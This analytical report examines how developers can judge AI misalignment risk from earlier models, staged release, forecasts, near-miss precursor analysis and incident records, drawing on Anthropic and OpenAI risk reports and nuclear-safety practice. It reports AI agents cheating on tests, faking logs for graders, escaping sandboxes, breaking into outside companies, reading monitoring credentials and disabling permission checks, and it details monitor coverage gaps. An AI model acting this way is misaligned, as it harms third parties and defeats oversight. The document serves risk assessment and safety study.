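Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relies partly on the records of earlier models. It considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might have "coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that it pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic reasons that people had used its earlier models so widely, sometimes for important work, that such goals would probably have produced warning signs, and it had seen none. It concludes that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such goals either, because it resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability.

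Anthropic writes that the argument cannot show that all its future models will be safe. The argument works only if the earlier model had similar training and was not much less capable, and if people watched it closely and saw no early warnings. It could also fail if someone tampered with the training data, or if a model hid its aims for months, as Bostrom feared, though Anthropic thinks current models could not do so without some visible failures. The report supports the argument with tests of Opus 4.6 itself.

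Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applied the argument to a bigger jump in ability. It assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and worked more autonomously than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic gave the experience with earlier models less weight this time but still counted it as some evidence. It rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before. Lowering the weight was right, but the update gives no rule for how much to lower it for a given jump in ability.

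The premise about warning signs also looks weaker than it did in February. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, although it had the whole transcript throughout. Anthropic sees less of ordinary use, so its confidence that it would have spotted warning signs there should be lower. The break-in does not refute the February conclusion, because the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, which is unlikely behavior for a system with a secret plan.

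### The EU's rule for similar models

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains a formal rule for carry-over. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) For a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, a company may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" if it meets all these conditions:

- The company can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
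- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

In return, the company can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, and it doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the full assessment.

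The benchmark condition is sensible because it should exclude most models that advance the frontier. The rule will mainly help companies that release smaller or cheaper versions of their existing models. The condition's weakness is that benchmarks usually measure what a model can do, while some of the most worrying differences are in what it tends to do. The rule mentions tendencies, but only known differences count, and a company that has never tested for a tendency will not know whether its models differ in it.

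A model can become a safe reference model by passing the Code's full risk assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, the company understands it well, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This second route comes close to treating a lack of reported harm as proof of safety.

### How much neighbouring models differ

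Anthropic gave eight of its models the simulated hacking test in which Mythos 5 had done badly. It counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious software package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another test, models had programming tasks they could finish only by probing the limits of their sealed environment.

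| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking test | Tried to leave the sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A prediction of Mythos 5's result in the hacking test based on the four Claude 4 models would have been between 20% and 40%, about half the true figure or less. A prediction for Mythos 5.1 based on Mythos 5 would then have been far too high. One kind of behaviour also doesn't predict another very well. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost level in the hacking test, but only Opus 5 ever tried to leave the sealed environment.

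Newer models were not better at everything. Anthropic also replayed transcripts of the real incidents up to the point where a model was about to do harm, then let other models take the next step. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while the much newer Opus 5 almost never did.

The percentages are a poor guide to what models do in real use, because an AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking test, it had correctly written that some or all of the situation was fake. Anthropic does not know how often real users create such conditions and is wary of using the results to rank its models precisely. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too wide to dismiss.

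Anthropic could not find a single cause for it, but identified one decision it now regrets, which was its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The first version had practised on tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. The second version did not get this practice, and its training also discouraged needless questions. Staff found the second version much more usable. Its safety test results were slightly worse, but within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

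A later experiment suggests that the missing practice mattered. Anthropic resumed the training from a midway point with more of the impossible tasks, then scored the resulting model for biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target was real. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had averaged about 2.4 on the same kind of test, so the fault had worsened from one Mythos model to the next.

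This weakens arguments that rest on similarity between models. Two versions of a model can share a name, a design and most of their training, and still behave differently under pressure. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Testing of earlier models had the same gap, so nobody could have foreseen the problem from their clean results either.

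The records of earlier models did, however, help predict the kind of fault to expect in Mythos 5, though not how bad it would be. Anthropic had already seen and written about milder biased reasoning and recklessness in those models. A fault in one model shows that the developer's methods can produce it, which is a good reason to look for it in the next. The absence of a fault in one model is much weaker evidence about the next, because a small change in training may be enough to bring the fault out.

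### Releasing a model in stages

If an old model's record is a poor substitute for the new model's own, a developer can build up a new record cautiously. Bishop and colleagues describe a maker of driverless cars that starts with 80% confidence in its design and wants to be 90% confident of no accident at each step. It runs one test car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. After these 13 car-months without an accident, it can run the nine cars for about another four months and still be 90% confident of no accident.

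AI developers already do something similar, though without the arithmetic. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before a small group of customers did. Opus 4.6 was the first model for which Anthropic studied conversations from a trial with outside users, who had agreed to share them. Anthropic found moderate differences from Opus 4.5 and nothing seriously unexpected, but the results varied with the evaluation method.

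Staged release has a great advantage in that it provides evidence about the model being released rather than an earlier one, but the early users may not be representative of later ones. A company's engineers are unlikely to include a fraudster or a lonely teenager, and selected customers may have better security than the public. The stages also take time. A developer that started with 1,000 users and tripled the number every month would need 13 months to reach a billion, while leading models have typically been overtaken in about seven weeks. Most developers will therefore take bigger steps, and the bigger the step, the more they rely on what they believed at the start.

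Developers could also expand a model's permissions in stages. An agent might only propose changes to files for its first month, with a person approving each one, and be allowed to make changes itself only if its proposals were sound. This would test the model on realistic work before its mistakes could do much harm, though it might behave differently once nobody was checking.

### Forecasting from test requests

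A developer can also try to predict a new model's rare failures from tests of that model alone, without any deployment history. Jones and colleagues tried this when they forecast Claude's answers to dangerous requests.

A request's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

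The forecast depends on a regularity among the riskiest requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. As n grows, −log Q(n) tends to shrink by the same proportion for every tenfold increase in n. Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) has then fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be about 2.7 at one request in 10,000 and 1.8 at one in 100,000. A developer should then expect the most effective of 100,000 requests to work about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

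Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest requests in each test. Its forecasts for the single riskiest request were too low less than half as often as those of a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests. They also tried their method on a different kind of problem, giving Claude 100,000 sets of background instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method worked fairly well here too. Its forecasts of Claude's highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

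The largest sets in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but a public chatbot receives billions of requests, and checking a forecast at that scale would be too expensive. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which ten the test happens to produce. An answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what an agent does with real tools.

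Above all, the method forecasts how a model will behave only on more requests of the same kind. A developer could have run it on thousands of ordinary hacking exercises without learning how Mythos 5 would behave in an exercise with no permitted solution and an open internet connection. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecasts continuously on live traffic. A developer could then see the risk rising as users' requests changed, and might have time to act before the first harmful answer.

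## What do near misses say about larger harms?

Forecasts based on test requests use answers that came close to being harmful. Analysts of rare accidents have long used real near misses in a similar way, because a severe accident usually requires several failures, and some of those failures happen fairly often.

Suppose a fault occurs in one use in 100, a safeguard then fails one time in 100, and a backup fails one time in 100 after that, so an accident happens about once in a million uses. After 10,000 uses there has probably been no accident, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the accident rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. But about 100 faults have occurred, and about one of them has got past the safeguard. Counts of these lesser events, combined with separate tests of the backup, give a much better estimate of the accident rate.

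A *precursor* is a lesser event that completes some of the steps leading to a severe accident. On 24 September 1977, a pressure-relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated that the Davis-Besse event had about a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

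### How the nuclear programme works

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. The NRC had an advantage that AI regulators lack. Sattison (2004) explains in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that plants already had a legal duty to report any failure of a safety function, and that NRC inspectors stationed at every plant would notice if they didn't. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

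According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers first compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discard about 85% of reports. An analyst then places each remaining event on an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with a disturbance and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Some paths end with a safe reactor and others with core damage.

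Next, the analyst changes the probabilities to match the event. Whatever failed gets a probability of failure of 1. Most systems that worked keep their ordinary probability of failure, because they might not have worked. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to core damage and adds up the paths:

**P(core damage | event) = sum over all paths to core damage of (product of the probabilities along the path)**

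If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the reactor, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Any period when faults overlapped needs its own calculation. For example, an emergency generator might fail its monthly test, and engineers might find that it had not been working since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, neither generator was available on those days.

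An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2024 the programme received 165 reports, analysed 24 of them, and identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection and had no report.

A storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa illustrates the method. On 10 August 2020, winds of up to about 130 miles an hour damaged all six power lines supplying the plant. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators powered its safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator, but operators bypassed it and the generator kept running.

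In the NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021), the analyst set the probabilities of the loss of power and the clogged strainer to 1, but still gave the generators a chance of failing even though both had run throughout. The overall probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The most likely path, in which both generators and both high-pressure water pumps fail, contributed about 35% of that probability. The overall probability would have been about ten times higher without the plant's portable pumps and generators, which nobody needed to use that day.

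### The same calculation for an AI agent

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. A developer is testing an AI agent in a sealed environment, and the agent looks for a way out. It can break into an outside organisation only if the network block fails (1 in 10), staff and monitors don't stop it in time (1 in 5), and the organisation's own defences fail (1 in 4). One in 50 such break-ins causes serious damage.

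| What happened | Steps set to 1 | Chance that it would have gone on to serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| The network block stopped the agent | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| The block failed, and staff stopped the agent | Block fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| The block and staff both failed, and the outside organisation kept the agent out | Block fails, staff fail | 1 in 200 |

A record would list all three events as near misses, but an attempt that only the outside organisation stopped adds 50 times as much expected harm as one that the block stopped.

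The calculation assumes that the probability of each step stays the same whatever went wrong before it. Unlike a diesel generator in a plant, an agent can look for weak points in the rest of the system, and one skilled enough to get past a network block may also be good at evading monitors. If staff would fail to stop such an agent three times in five, the figure in the middle row rises to 3 in 1,000. Axios noted that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems in July 2026, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The agents also shared what they learned with one another, so later attempts could start further along.

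The NRC also has decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, and a computer model of each plant. AI developers have nothing comparable, so their absolute numbers would be very rough. They could still use the method to decide which of two near misses to investigate first.

### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

In a notice to plant operators about the storm at Duane Arnold, the NRC (2021) concluded that the plant's design was adequate to withstand the storm, but it also called the probability of core damage high. The event can therefore be seen both as evidence that the safeguards worked and as evidence that the plant came too close to disaster.

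These conclusions are compatible. A near miss in which a safeguard holds is evidence that the safeguard works, but it is also evidence of how often the safeguard will be needed, which can matter much more.

Suppose a developer believes that agents try to leave a sealed test once in a million runs. It also believes that the network block fails one time in ten, as firmly as if it had watched ten attempts and seen one get through, so it expects one escape in ten million runs. The developer then searches the logs of 9,000 runs and finds nine attempts, all of which the block stopped. Its estimate of the block's failure rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 19. But attempts now seem to happen once in 1,000 runs, so it should expect an escape about once in 19,000 runs, over 500 times as often as before. If the developer had already known the rate of attempts, the nine blocked attempts would only have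 lowered its estimate of the escape risk.

It also matters whether the same thing would prevent the harm next time. Engineers maintain emergency generators so that they will start in a storm, but if an agent stopped only because it ran out of time, no one can count on that happening at the right moment again.

#### Why people feel safer afterwards

People tend to choose the reassuring interpretation of a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss in which chance prevented failure, or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure differed significantly. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little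 reason to investigate near misses.

In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. One group read about earlier near misses. In one of the experiments, Dillon and Tinsley left the paragraph about near misses out of the comparison group's text. Those who had read about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. People can reasonably lower their estimate of danger after repeated survival, so Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were just learning from the evidence. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure.

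The way people describe a near miss seems to affect how much risk they take. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Their cases included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. These were choices in experiments, and a safety engineer with a checklist may do better, but NASA staff showed the same tendency when they rated a manager.

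#### Feynman on the space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found this reasoning at NASA after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets had failed. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, and officials had treated those flights' safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

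One argument was that the worst erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, which gave "a safety factor of three". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because engineers designed the beam not to crack. The seals' design did not allow for any erosion, and nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. Feynman also compared the earlier flights to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

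NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident, but a 1-in-100 risk would produce that record 79% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the managers' figure was only about 1.3. Feynman pointed out that the near failures were far more informative. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen almost nothing but perfect flights. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011.

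Feynman also described how changing a definition can remove failures from a record. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, NASA's defenders proposed counting only blades that broke completely, and by that standard no engine had failed. He accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but doubted that anyone knew they did.

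### The accident pyramid

If near misses and severe accidents occurred in a fixed ratio, a count of near misses could be used to estimate the number of severe accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed such a ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers have since drawn this ratio as a pyramid, and many have inferred that cutting minor accidents will cut major ones in proportion.

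Later researchers could not check Heinrich's ratio because they could not find his records. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is a well-known counterexample to the idea that fewer minor injuries mean a lower risk of disaster. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they do not stop a tower from overfilling with fuel, as happened at Texas City.

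The ratio of milder to more serious events also varied in the nuclear programme's own figures. Among the precursors that Sattison lists for 1990, 11 had a chance of core damage between one in a million and one in 100,000, and six had a chance between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. In 1991, under the same risk models, the more serious kind outnumbered the milder kind by 13 to six.

Counts can also stay level while the risk changes. The programme found 169 precursors for 1969–1979 and 58 for the next two years, so they had become no rarer. But the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell by a factor of 14, from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, because the later events were less dangerous. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half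 of the other 72 would have nearly halved the count but removed less than a fifth of the risk.

Heinrich's idea works better for accidents of a single kind than when his ratio is applied across the different kinds that happen at the same workplace. Someone who slips on a wet stair may be unhurt, bruised or killed, and drying the stair prevents all three outcomes.

### When minor AI incidents share a cause with severe ones

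A useful test is whether removing the cause of a minor incident would also make a severe one less likely. There is good evidence that removing the cause of cheating on tests sometimes would.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach partly to its training methods. In May 2026, it unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet without internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get internet access through an internal server, but failed. By the end of the month, other agents had succeeded. In another training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

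Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the breach. Most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that looked up an answer and agents that broke into a company to steal one were both trying to get credit for a task they could not otherwise complete.

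OpenAI's account suggests that the faked logs METR found were more like cheating than a plan to escape human control. The agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. None of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read. A habit of deceiving graders could still become dangerous in a model that had more serious behavior to hide.

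OpenAI's history cannot show that cheating in training caused the later break-in, because greater ability might have led to both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to showing causation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

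This is strong evidence that cheating in training can lead to much worse behaviour. However, the model had far more practice at cheating than a developer would normally allow, and another AI model simulated all the systems it attacked. Anthropic adds that cheating is not the only cause of such incidents. The company had already treated cheating as a precursor to worse behaviour in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

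Most cheating leads to nothing serious. An agent that finds an answer in a project's old files has completed few of the steps needed for a break-in. An agent that has used a password nobody gave it, reached a system outside its task or altered a log has completed more of them. Developers should therefore give these events much more weight than ordinary cheating, even if they are much rarer.

Fixing all everyday factual errors, by contrast, would not make agents less likely to break into another company. When a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, it has usually guessed because it didn't know. More capable models may make fewer factual errors while becoming better at hacking, so the number of minor incidents could fall as the danger rises. A low error rate would therefore not be evidence against a catastrophe of this kind.

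Factual errors can be precursors to other harms. A model that gets a date wrong may also get a drug dose wrong, and one wrong dose can kill a patient. Some mistakes about the world also have more in common with the break-ins than they appear to. When Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of an exercise, the error seems to have come from reasoning biased towards finishing the task rather than from a gap in knowledge.

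An investigator has to know the causes to apply the test. Ezell and colleagues divide them into flaws in how developers built the system, conditions in which people use it, and errors in the agent's own reasoning. Flaws in the system deserve the most attention because a single one can produce a class of incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become far too flattering, possibly because several changes to its training had combined badly. Telling someone that a mediocre poem is brilliant does little harm, but the same tendency could lead a model to agree with a person who is delusional or suicidal. Complaints about flattery could therefore be an early sign of much more serious harm.

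### OpenAI's early alert

OpenAI's staff had some reason to be reassured when they let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. The security tool had detected agents scanning the internal network, but agents in such a test are supposed to probe computers, and no outside company had reported any harm.

The precursor method gives a less reassuring result. The agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, which nobody had intended, so an analyst would set the probability of those steps to 1. The alert would not count as a successful safeguard, because it did not stop any of this activity. The episode ended only when the server crashed a week later, which was luck because nobody had designed it to crash when agents misused it.

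Staff closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents began using a different flaw in the same server software the day after testing resumed. OpenAI had repaired the server without dealing with what drove the agents to attack it, and the test still contained the tasks that no model had solved. Feynman criticised NASA for a similar mistake when it flew again without understanding why its seals eroded.

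This is easier to see now than it was in June. Security teams receive many alerts, and the staff who handled this one did not know what would follow. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But staff did not need to foresee the breach to act, because even a one-in-1,000 chance of serious damage would have justified pausing one test for a few days to find out why its agents were messaging one another.

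The breach at Hugging Face is itself a precursor to something worse. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team caught them, evidence that its safeguards worked. But the agents were looking for answers to a test, and the damage would probably have been greater if their task had given them a reason to destroy something.

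## How should incident data enter a risk assessment?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report and raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model working inside an organisation uses its access to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so makes serious harm more likely later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's reason for the change as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Even so, Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

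### The argument behind the rating

The assessment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff use both heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic lists eight ways models could lead to catastrophe. They could hold back effort on safety research, sabotage it, plant hidden flaws in code, poison the training data of later models, copy themselves out of the company, run inside it without supervision, undermine research at other AI companies, or undermine government decisions.

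Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. The company already knows about some of it. Unknown misalignment may be *pervasive*, which means that it would show up across a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, which means that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

**risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents**

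Adding up the three products gives the risk from misalignment that arises by accident. Eight claims support the conclusion that the total is small.

| Anthropic's claim | How the 2026 incidents bear on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly | Very little. In the four break-ins, Claude did not try to hide what it had done |
| 2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low | They weaken it. Recklessness of a kind that Anthropic had already seen led to real break-ins |
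| 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | They weaken it, because it relies partly on a lack of warning signs in earlier models |
| 4. The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | They weaken it. The behaviour appeared in a set-up that no pre-release test had included |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | They weaken it. One break-in went unnoticed for about seven months |
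| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | They weaken it for the same reason |
| 7. The eight routes cover what matters | They cast doubt on it. Breaking into a stranger's system to finish a task fits none of the routes well |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Not at all |

Some of this evidence arrived after the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that on 14 August Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The fourth break-in became public only in September. However, Anthropic had already lowered its confidence in one part of claim 3. It had concluded from experiments with deliberately misaligned models that misalignment that severe was unlikely to arise by accident, but it was less sure of this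 after the Hugging Face breach.

Incident data could undermine Claim 5 more than any other claim. For harms that people could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try several times and that many of the attempts would happen where the company monitors its models. It expects the monitors to catch at least one attempt and staff to then stop the rest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic had not noticed real break-ins among 141,006 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

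That objection is strong, but it applies to only part of what Anthropic monitors. According to the security blog, a monitor reads 25% of the potentially damaging actions that agents take through the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of the other internal traffic in which models use tools. All the incidents behind the new rating happened in that other traffic, so they are poor evidence about how well Anthropic monitors its coding agents.

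Even a monitor that samples only 0.2% of requests has a 63% chance of reading at least one request from a run that makes 500, if it samples each one independently. It must then detect any problem in what it reads, and the alarm must pass a second filter. That filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but thezvi notes that it also discarded most of the true alarms in two of Anthropic's evaluations.

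### Was one step the right size?

A record of a break-in that goes unread in a company's logs for months is new evidence about how well the company monitors its systems, which claims 3 and 5 both depend on. The Next Web nevertheless attributed the change to uncertainty rather than new evidence, and the security blog called it a precaution that Anthropic's formal reasoning did not require.

Uncertainty can also raise a risk by itself, because a small chance that a reassuring argument is wrong can account for almost all of the total risk, as in Strigini's example. If that chance grows from 1% to 5%, the risk may rise almost fivefold, even though the argument is still very probably right.

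thezvi thinks that "low" is the least the evidence allows and leans towards "medium". The blogger's neatest point is arithmetical. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, and claim 8 rates one part as "low", so "very low" was never available. The blogger also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than the pervasive kind, since the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. And if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has by definition failed to detect it, which is a bad start for preventing the harm.

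The main evidence against "medium" came in September, when Anthropic reported on the transcripts of the break-ins. Each model was pursuing the task that Anthropic had set, and the company found no other goals, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. This behavior is very different from quietly corrupting safety research, though Anthropic also wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known faults could be.

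The judgment of "low" also has some outside support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. The review concerns a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research too much, and METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that danger.

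Raising the risk rating by one step was a reasonable response to the incidents, probably the smallest reasonable one. Nobody can judge the size of the increase more precisely, because "very low", "low" and "medium" have no numbers attached. Anthropic's method is easier to fault. It left most of its claims unchanged and added some caution at the end, when it could have lowered its confidence in the specific claims that the incidents had weakened. A general caution doesn't identify which premise failed, so the next assessment may start from the same premises.

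### Four uses for incident data

The most direct use of incident data is as a *base rate*, or how often something has happened in similar cases. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The first figure is the better starting point for assessing what Mythos 5 does with open internet access and no safeguards against hacking, and the second for estimating how often a large, mixed collection of tests goes wrong.

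Public databases are much less suitable for this purpose. For example, one forecast is that incidents in the AI Incident Database could grow 6 to 11 times in five years, or 43% to 62% a year. This forecast covers only the number of entries, and entries about chatbots and self-harm multiplied while each conversation probably became safer. If use grew sixfold over the five years and nothing else changed, entries would too.

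The forecast also gives a death and an embarrassing chatbot reply the same weight. Some databases count warnings as well. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) records the August Risk Report itself. A forecast of entries can help a database's editors decide how many people they need, but a government can't use it to estimate how much more dangerous AI will become.

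Incident data can also be used to check a scenario model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a developer's agents will break into an outside organisation once in ten years, and the logs then show four break-ins in six months. The model's expected number for that period is 0.05, and the chance of four or more would be about one in four million. But Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in one supplier's misconfigured tests. If incidents with a shared cause count as one event, the chance of seeing at least one event is about one in 20, which is a good reason to re-examine the model but not enough to discard it.

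Incidents can also test a risk assessment's list of scenarios, but only if the assessors did not have those incidents in mind when they drew up the list. thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic's eight routes, arguing that having answers to eight dangers the company thought of is little evidence that it could handle one it didn't think of.

It helps to combine incident data with tests, because incidents can reveal what agents are inclined to do under real conditions, while tests are better at finding the most they could do. METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment alongside its test results in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026). METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves,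 but could not have made it very robust.

Third, an incident can be evidence about a single safeguard. The August Risk Report describes an incident in which Anthropic was neither logging an employee's use of AI nor covering it with automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no log to confirm this.

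A single incident in which permission checks and monitoring were both missing shows that this can happen, which separate failure rates for each would not have revealed, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Assessors also need a count of the times safeguards held. Every incident that gets through is a case where the safeguards failed, so an assessor who looked only at incidents would conclude that safeguards never work.

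Re-running an incident can supply some of the missing cases. In one of the 2026 break-ins, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. The model may have stopped by chance the first time, and a tally of "one attack, stopped" would have overstated how reliably it stops.

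Finally, an incident can trigger a reassessment, which requires no probabilities. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused higher-risk parts of its training for several weeks. It found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. But a trigger depends on somebody noticing the incident, so a company also needs fixed dates for reassessment.

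### What the rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice uses incident data in several of these ways. When a company that has signed the Code lists a model's risks, it must consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. The Code suggests incident databases as one source of background information. If incidents or near misses undermine the company's earlier conclusions, it must revisit its safety framework and its report on the model without waiting for the next scheduled review. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a rating in words, such as "low", can comply.

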